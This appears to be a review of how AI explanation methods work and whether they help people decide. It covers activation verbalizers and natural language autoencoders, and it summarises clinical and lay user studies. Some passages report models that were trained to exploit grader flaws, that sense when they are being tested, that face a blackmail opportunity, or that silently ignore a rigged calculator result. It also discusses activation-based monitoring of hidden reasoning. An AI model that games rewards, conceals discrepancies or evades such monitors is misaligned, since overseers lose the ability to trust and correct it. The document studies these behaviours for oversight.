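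Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method that uses the model's internal state, but on one task a method that only prompts the model did better. The strongest prompting method was to start a sentence such as "The secret is..." in the user's turn and let the model finish it. A developer should probably try that first, since it takes almost no work.

The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% either way. When they asked one oracle about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a fabricated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

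As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe them, *Predictive Concept Decoders* constrain the verbalizer more tightly by first passing the activation through a small set of learned concepts. The verbalizer's answer can then depend only on those concepts and on what the verbalizer learned in training. A user can inspect the active concepts, but someone still has to label them, which raises the same difficulties as labeling the features of a sparse autoencoder.

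### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised training covers only properties that researchers know how to plant or look up. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, need no questions or answers. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens and a *reconstructor* that turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original activation, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

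Both models start as copies of the base model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, and a final linear step converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimises

loss = average over h and z of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the original activation, rescaled to length 1, *z* is an explanation that the verbalizer wrote for it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

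variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output is a choice of words, which can't be adjusted gradually. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

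When both models started as plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense and training was unstable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone usually brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. For one open model with 27 billion weights, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

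The warm start also determines what the explanations look like. Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text, without access to activations, so the verbalizer first learned to imitate guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with false sentences

The loss depends only on the reconstructor's output activation, so the sentences don't have to be true. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, a sentence about the weather stands for low blood oxygen. L2X's selector did something similar when it encoded a digit in the position of one pixel.

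False sentences can also improve the reconstruction without any code. If a text is about Korean court records, a false claim that it mentions a particular Korean king misleads the reader but still points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

The loss also doesn't measure what mattered for the output. The toy patient's activations are (2, 1, 3). Without the rescaling, a reconstruction of (1, 1, 3) has a squared error of 1, and one of (2, 1, 1) has a squared error of 4. But the first gets the oxygen wrong and lowers the score from 2.8 to 1.3, which reverses the recommendation, while the second gets the scanner wrong and lowers the score only to 2.6. An NLA that explains 70% of the variance could therefore miss the part that decided the recommendation.

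### Evidence that the explanations reflect the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by changing the wording of the explanations and measuring the reconstruction again. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Such changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained much more, but compression also removes real information.

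They also tested whether editing an explanation could change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and called the difference between the two reconstructions Δ. They then added this difference to the model's activation:

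h → h + α‖h‖ × (Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖)

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan to rhyme. A second experiment addresses this concern better. Researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a note that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference, odd answers became more common, even though the edit mentioned no odd number. A random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public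 interface.

In other cases, the explanations led researchers to a cause they could confirm separately. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the message, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for training data that would produce this behavior and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

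In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method that traces the effects of features through the network supported this.

### Invented details

The explanations also contain many false statements. One explanation of the rhyming prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. They call the rate of false claims "substantial". It stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

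Better reconstruction evidently doesn't make an NLA's sentences truer, at least over the range tested. This is the most important result about NLAs for anyone who wants to use them as explanation modules, because it means a developer can't count on longer training to reduce false claims.

Some kinds of claims were more reliable than others:

- Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Even the false claims usually had something to do with the text.
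- Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once.
- Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, on average. The difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for their themes and checking findings by other methods. That is sensible for a researcher with a long transcript, who can look for patterns across many tokens. It would be harder for a doctor, who may need a detail such as "low blood oxygen" when the theme is only "something about breathing".

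All these checks cover statements about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. Statements about what the model was thinking are harder to check, but they are the ones that would explain a recommendation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check one of these, that the model suspects it is being tested. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they varied conditions that should affect it. The explanations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and when the researchers made the test questions more realistic, these mentions became rarer or stayed about as common. On a set of programming problems, 26% of the model's responses had at least one explanation that mentioned testing, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's website.

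This supports using the explanations to compare sets of conversations, but it is weaker support for relying on any single explanation. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It sometimes openly wrote that it was suspicious, yet the explanations of the tokens right next to those words did not mention the suspicion.

### Does the verbalizer need the activations?

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of a language model already encodes many facts before it receives any activation. If it answers a question about France correctly, it may have extracted the answer from the activation, or it may have extracted only the word "France" and supplied the rest itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) designed tests to distinguish these cases. They call information *privileged* if someone can get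 it by inspecting the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

They started with a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that verbalizers succeed. Its questions are about facts such as the currency of a country that the base model has just read about. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers on six kinds of question for two base models.

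| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA data | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbalizer (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model with the text and no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the recovered text. For Llama, this again scored 0.64 on average. These results show that a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a verbalizer used what the base model knew, though they do not prove that the verbalizers ignored it.

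In a stricter test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and other attributes. The verbalizer had no access to the biographies. When the attributes fitted the names (a person with a typically Italian name might come from Italy, for example), the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizers' answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the base model had learned. When the researchers made up the countries and foods as well, the LatentQA verbalizer got no answers right.

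They then taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead of the base model. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the base model had never learned the facts, but the LatentQA verbalizer gave the made-up answer to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. This is a clear case of confabulation, because the facts could only have come from the verbalizer.

The failures in the other direction may be partly because the activations didn't hold the invented facts in a readable form. Even a simple probe trained for the purpose got only about 25% right on a related set. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, and their oracles did somewhat better, reaching about 14% on open models (compared with 5% without training) and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word test also suggests that verbalizers can convey privileged information, because the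 word appears nowhere in the text. But on the tests that require such information, most of their answers have been wrong.

(Tests of whether models can report on their own states have a similar weakness. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models on tasks that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection.)

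Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but the same question applies to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on their benchmarks, and they use the scores only to compare NLAs with one another. They also ran an auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent with an NLA uncovered this motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% of the time without an NLA.

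The verbalizer in that game began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the secret motive. An auditor may not mind, because the aim is to find the motive by any means. It would matter for explaining a single answer, since the verbalizer might mention the motive even if the activation didn't contain it. Some evidence counts against this worry. An NLA trained on a later layer rarely mentioned the grading system, although it started from the same weights, and earlier work had not found the relevant features in later layers either. Feeding the verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test.

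### How much confidence to place in an answer

A module that is often wrong can still be useful if it indicates which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues say that a main limitation of their oracles is that they lack such an indication and usually give an answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of adding a confidence score. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The paper tests four oracles on the secret-word task with 20 words. When the oracles answered freely, they named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases.

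Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

Asking an oracle the same question 20 times and counting how often it gave its most common answer worked much better than relying on its stated confidence. In one pair of examples where the secret word was "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but the right answer appeared in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. The best amount of randomness in the sampling differed between oracles, but five words with known answers were enough to set it.

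The best results came when Torrielli and colleagues scored each of the 20 candidate words by the probability the oracle gave it, instead of using free-text answers. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%, and at least nine in ten of the most confident half of the answers were right. Most of the wrong free-text answers had been general words such as "secret" or "password" rather than other candidates. The oracles' probabilities evidently contained more information than their written answers.

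A hospital could often draw up such a list, with low oxygen, improvement and the portable scanner as candidates. But the method divides all its confidence among the listed candidates, so if the network had reacted to an unlisted mark on the film, the module would still name one of the three. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list and has to use agreement between samples instead. The samples can agree and still be wrong, because a verbalizer that relies on its own knowledge can make the same mistake 20 times.

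### Reducing confabulation

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce false claims by splitting the work between two models. The first reconstructs the original text from an activation without seeing any question. The second answers questions using only the reconstructed text. A user can read that text to check whether it supports an answer.

The first model learns to imitate the original texts and then goes through several rounds of preference training. In each round, it writes eight reconstructions per activation, which are scored on how well they preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. Training then makes the higher-scoring reconstructions more likely than the lower-scoring ones. On six kinds of short text, this raised the overall score of a small model reading a larger model's activations from 0.389 to 0.624. The best earlier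 method scored 0.492.

They also tried the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which are closer to the hospital example than anything else in this section. The table compares the method, before and after preference training, with three verbalizers trained on questions.

| | Three question-trained verbalizers | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
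| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |
| Gave the right name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
| Gave the right sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| Recovered the key clinical finding | 1–4% | 11% | 12% |

The drop in invented names is large and useful, but it comes mainly from leaving names out. Preference training also made the method worse at giving the patient's sex, to the point where it was no better than a model that had received no information about the patient, and made its texts much more repetitive. A doctor would want the key finding more than the name, but no method recovered that finding in more than 12% of cases.

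Zhao and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if it is true to the text that the base model read. An explanation with a perfect score on their test would reproduce the patient's record, which the hospital already has. The doctor would learn nothing false about the patient, but would not learn how the network used the record, which Li and colleagues call privileged information.

### Verbalizers as monitors

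Reading activations has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so someone who monitors only the text will miss more of its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how this has changed plans at Anthropic.

Lindsey argues that this makes it more important to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, as verbalizers do. In May 2026, however, Anthropic considered NLAs too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, because they produce hundreds of tokens for every activation. It had used them in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where researchers could try to confirm the findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

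A monitor can be useful even if it confabulates a good deal, as long as people or other tools check what it flags. A doctor who receives one sentence about one patient has no such check unless the module provides it. With an NLA, the module could do so by repeating the rabbit experiment on that patient's case. It would change "low oxygen" to "normal oxygen" in the explanation, add the resulting difference to the base model's activation and check whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the doctor has some evidence that the sentence describes something the model used. If it doesn't, the sentence may be false, or the edit may have failed, as it did about half the time with the rabbit.

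## Do these explanations help people make better decisions?

A doctor who reads "low blood oxygen" or looks up patient B still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The explanation helps if the doctor accepts more of the network's correct recommendations or rejects more of its wrong ones. Many studies instead measure whether people like the explanation or trust the system more, but people can do both without making better decisions.

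### Four outcomes

User studies measure four different things:

- *Satisfaction* is how clear and helpful people find the explanation.
- *Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the system will help them reach their goal. It differs from *reliance*, which is how far they actually follow its advice.
- *Error detection* is how well people can tell the model's wrong outputs from its right ones.
- *Joint accuracy* is how often a person who has the model's help makes the right final decision.

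Joint accuracy can hide a drop in how many of the model's errors people catch. Suppose the toy hospital's network is right about 80 of 100 patients, and the only decision is whether to admit each patient.

| | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

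The explanations raise joint accuracy by two points, but the doctor catches only 4 of the network's errors instead of 10, and would do just as well by accepting every output. If the network were right about only 60 patients and the doctor accepted the same shares of its right and wrong outputs, the explanations would reduce the number of right decisions from 71 to 65. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs *over-reliance*. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

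Explanations can raise satisfaction and trust without improving decisions, because a module gives reasons for wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and people can find those reasons clear without knowing which recommendations are wrong. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

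Explanations are sometimes meant to get people to accept a recommendation. *Explanation in Recommender Systems* (McSherry, 2005) describes a 2000 experiment in which Herlocker and colleagues tested explanations on users of MovieLens, a film recommender. The most convincing was a chart of the ratings that similar users had given the film. The second most convincing was a statement of how often the system had predicted correctly for that user. Some explanations made people less willing to accept a recommendation than no explanation did. The experiment measured acceptance, so it does not show whether people chose films they enjoyed more.

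McSherry's own system, Top Case, gives a shopper a more useful kind of reason. It asks about one preference at a time and stops when no further answer could change the product it recommends. It gives this as its justification, so the shopper knows there is no point in answering more questions. That reason follows from the matching formula and does not depend on persuasive wording.

### Past cases for misread digits

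Keane's group ran user studies of twin systems, using a network that reads handwritten digits. Participants saw a digit and the network's answer, either alone or with similar training images, and rated how correct the answer was. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two such experiments with 349 people, and in both, the similar images made misclassifications seem more correct. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in three studies with error rates from 3% to 60%. People still recognised the errors as errors, but saw them as "less incorrect". The similar images did not change their view of correct answers.

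The participants may not be mistaken in this, since past cases can show that an error was understandable, as with the 6 that a network read as a 0. A developer can use that information to debug the network. But a doctor needs to know that the answer is wrong, and an explanation that makes the error look reasonable makes it harder to notice.

The explanations did not improve people's trust in the network, but errors reduced it. In the experiments with 349 people, trust fell once the error rate passed about 4%, and people also rated the network as less correct and less reasonable. Kenny and colleagues put the start of the decline at 3%.

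Everyone in those studies had been reading such digits since childhood. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers both familiar digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Each participant judged 21 of the model's answers per script, 9 of them wrong, and saw three similar training images with every answer.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
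|---|---|---|
| Correct answers recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average helpfulness of the images for wrong answers (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the errors in the unfamiliar script, Kannada, yet rated the images as no less helpful there. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not improve error detection for Kannada, but their design cannot establish this because nobody judged the digits without explanations. The study does show that similar images do not make up for not knowing how much a symbol can vary before it becomes a different one.

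### Past cases or heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared past cases with heatmaps directly. They asked 320 lay people whether an image network's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were *adversarial* images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail.

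| Explanation | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap (the region that most raises the score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday subjects, the past cases did best. Before each question, all groups, including the one with no explanation, saw three random training images of the predicted class, so the advantage comes from showing *similar* examples, not just from showing what the class looks like.

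On ordinary photographs of everyday subjects, weighted to match the usual mix of easy and hard ones, all three heatmaps raised joint accuracy by 6 to 8 points over the network alone. Showing the confidence score without a heatmap raised it by about half as much. The heatmaps' added benefit probably did not come from explaining the network's reasoning, because people did about as well with the heatmap of the main object as with GradCAM. The main-object heatmap highlights whatever stands out in the photograph and contains no information about the network.

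Similar images helped when people could see a mismatch. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the three lorikeets retrieved from the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the photographed bird lacked. With dogs, the retrieved images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, and lay people could not tell them apart. On adversarial photographs of dogs, explanations of either kind tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. On ordinary photographs of dogs, similar images gave the best result, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the network alone.

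Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. Those shown similar images judged 76.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 68.0% for those shown GradCAM, but one group had only six people and the other five. By contrast, according to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found in 2024 that radiologists did better with explanations that marked features of the image in front of them than with prototypes.

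*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 people in total. The studies tested GradCAM and three networks with built-in explanations, one that sums up a heatmap and two that compare parts of the image with patches of training images. When participants saw one prediction about a bird's species with its explanation, they believed 54% to 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the method. There was no group without explanations, so some of this trust may come from a general tendency to agree with a computer.

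In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the right one. With GradCAM they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Participants still said that, on average, a network without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

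### Similar images or a list of probabilities

Dermatologists already learn from pictures of earlier patients, so explanation by past cases looks well suited to skin cancer diagnosis. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) found in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval* that diagnoses based on similar images were about as accurate as those based on a network's probabilities. They suggested that the images might help clinicians more than the probabilities.

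Two years later, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite result. In the study, 302 raters, most of them dermatologists or trainees, chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one kind of support. Seeing the network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but seeing similar images did not improve it. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and increasingly ignored the images over time.

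The comparison is limited evidence against using past cases as explanations, because it tested them as a replacement for a recommendation. Raters saw the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all, and had to work out the answer from the resemblances. An explanation module would also give the recommendation, and this study does not show whether adding cases to the probabilities would have helped.

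### Choosing more typical cases

If people miss errors because they do not know what a class normally looks like, a module could show them typical examples in place of the nearest ones. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried this on the Kannada digits. Their method uses LIME and a relative of SHAP to find the regions of the image that matter for each digit. It also makes a typical image of the digit by taking the median of every pixel across the training examples. It then ranks the training images of the predicted digit by

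loss = Σ over important regions of ‖region × (training image − typical image)‖²

and displays the three with the lowest loss. When the network has misread a digit, the three examples look like clear cases of the wrong answer, and the mismatch is easier to see.

A study of 98 people compared typical cases with the nearest cases, which ordinary twin-system retrieval provides. Each person judged 36 answers, half of them wrong. People shown typical cases judged 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 65% for people shown the nearest cases. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per answer rather than 15.7. They rated wrong answers as less correct, at 2.49 out of 5 compared with 2.83, but the two groups rated correct answers almost the same. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who relied only on questionnaires would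 have missed the improvement.

The gain is modest and comes from one collection of clean, centred digits. The ranking formula does not include the new image, so the image can affect the ranking only through the predicted digit and the pool of candidates. The cases help people check the answer because they illustrate the class, but they show less about how the network processed this particular image.

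### Clinical experiments

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of how written explanations affect doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, now an old model. One of these got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, and the third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

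| Advice | Accuracy compared with no advice | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table only partly supports this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Some of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for these differences in accuracy. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only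 at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, but they note that this excludes cases where the advice could make the most difference.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment on explanations that use past cases. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each scan with parts of scans from the training data. On average, the clinicians' estimates were off by 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The last improvement was not significant, and the model alone was off by only 9.4 days.

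The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their trust did not. Some performed worse with the explanations than with the estimate alone. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. In an earlier study of prescribing, however, Nagendran and colleagues found no link between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten participants, the study could easily have missed real effects.

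The experiment closest to the toy hospital's problem used a deliberately biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Advice from the biased model, with explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports a fall of 11.3% for biased predictions in what appears to be the same study. If so, the explanations reduced the loss in accuracy only slightly.

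Recent experiments outside medicine have also given mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy on a difficult task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they learned the AI's answer, and explanations did not raise it further. Their confidence still rose over the course of the experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% without measurably reducing people's ability to override wrong advice. With that increase, someone who is right 60% of the time would be right about 63.5% of the time.

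A study that records only final decisions can overstate over-reliance on a model, because some people who agree with a wrong prediction would have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI support for lung pathology, which did not test explanations. Pathologists' final diagnoses matched the model's wrong prediction in 93 of 120 cases, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

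### Expertise, rival answers and checking

Less experienced users stand to gain the most from good advice and lose the most from bad advice. Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations helped less experienced clinicians but did not significantly benefit experts. In the skin cancer study by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, the least experienced raters gained most from seeing the model's probabilities, but they also tended to accept advice that contradicted a diagnosis they were confident about. When the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, raters at every level of experience did worse than they had without help.

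Explanations can widen the gap between experts and lay people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically when they saw explanations. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. An expert can add knowledge that the explanation lacks, such as how a Gordon setter differs from a mountain dog.

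Showing evidence for the rival answer should help people without such knowledge. A doctor who sees patient A, whom the network would not admit, next to patient B can judge which one the new patient resembles more. In the dog experiment, all three images showed the predicted breed, so people had no rival breed to compare it with. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether adding one would have helped.

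The studies that did show rival answers had discouraging results. People who compared four heatmaps did little better than chance when the network was wrong. Seeing 28 images of seven skin conditions did not help dermatologists, and radiologists given a list of five diagnoses followed a wrong top diagnosis more often than any other group. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) found that experts often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations but gave low scores to explanations that did the same. A single rival case that differs from the new one in a visible and relevant way may work better than a long list, but this still needs testing.

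Explanations helped most clearly when people could check them against the input. Anyone can see that a bird lacks the lorikeet's colours, and a doctor can look up the oxygen reading. But looking up the reading would not reveal that the second toy network relied on the scanner. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, lists relevant explanations, signals of certainty and feedback on performance among the factors that helped clinicians rely on AI appropriately. It links over-reliance to highly reassuring explanations and time pressure.

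### Is the method at fault, or the display?

Developers can reply that a poor result may reflect how a study presented the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values, separated the training patches by class although many of these networks do not work that way, and asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Kim and colleagues did simplify the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. For one network, which makes up to ten decisions in sequence, participants made only the last two.

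The objection is a fair defence of the networks, but it is less helpful to a hospital, because doctors will see a simplified version of any explanation that is too complicated to show in full, and that version needs testing. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues likewise say that another layout of similar images might still be useful. One way to separate the effect of the display from the effect of the cases is to keep the display fixed and change only the cases, as Ford and Keane did with typical and nearest digits. The improvement they found must come from the choice of cases.

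Whether explanations help also depends on the task. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with reviewers. But people can also use explanations to learn what to look for themselves, rather than to judge one output at a time. In the skin cancer study, heatmaps showed that the network focused unusually strongly on the surrounding skin when it diagnosed pigmented actinic keratosis, a sun-related condition that people often miss. The researchers then taught 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, which the students could do without seeing a heatmap or trusting the network. Their accuracy on that condition rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and on all conditions from 55.2% to 59.1%. The experiment compared the same students before and after the lesson, so practice may account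 for some of the gain.

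## Can an outside explanation be fully faithful, and does it have to be?

Most of the failures described so far belong to particular methods, so a better method might avoid them. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no method can avoid all of them. If an explanation matched the base model on every input, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A useful explanation is simpler than the model, so it must be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that developers should instead use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment.

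### What Rudin's argument rules out

Rudin has in mind a second model that reproduces most of the first model's behaviour. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is a wrong one.

An explanation model could match every output of the original and still be unfaithful, because it might use different features. Rudin's example is predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most models for this task use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but do not use race itself. An explanation model could therefore reproduce the predictions with a rule about race that the original never applied. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model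 to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

The argument works against an explanation that stands in for the whole model. But most explanation modules make narrower claims, about one recommendation or one part of the calculation, and these can be completely true. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a large decision tree. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings, too many for anyone to take in, but the ten answers that led to one prediction explain it exactly. Rudin accepts this for logical models, noting that a large model can still have small explanations.

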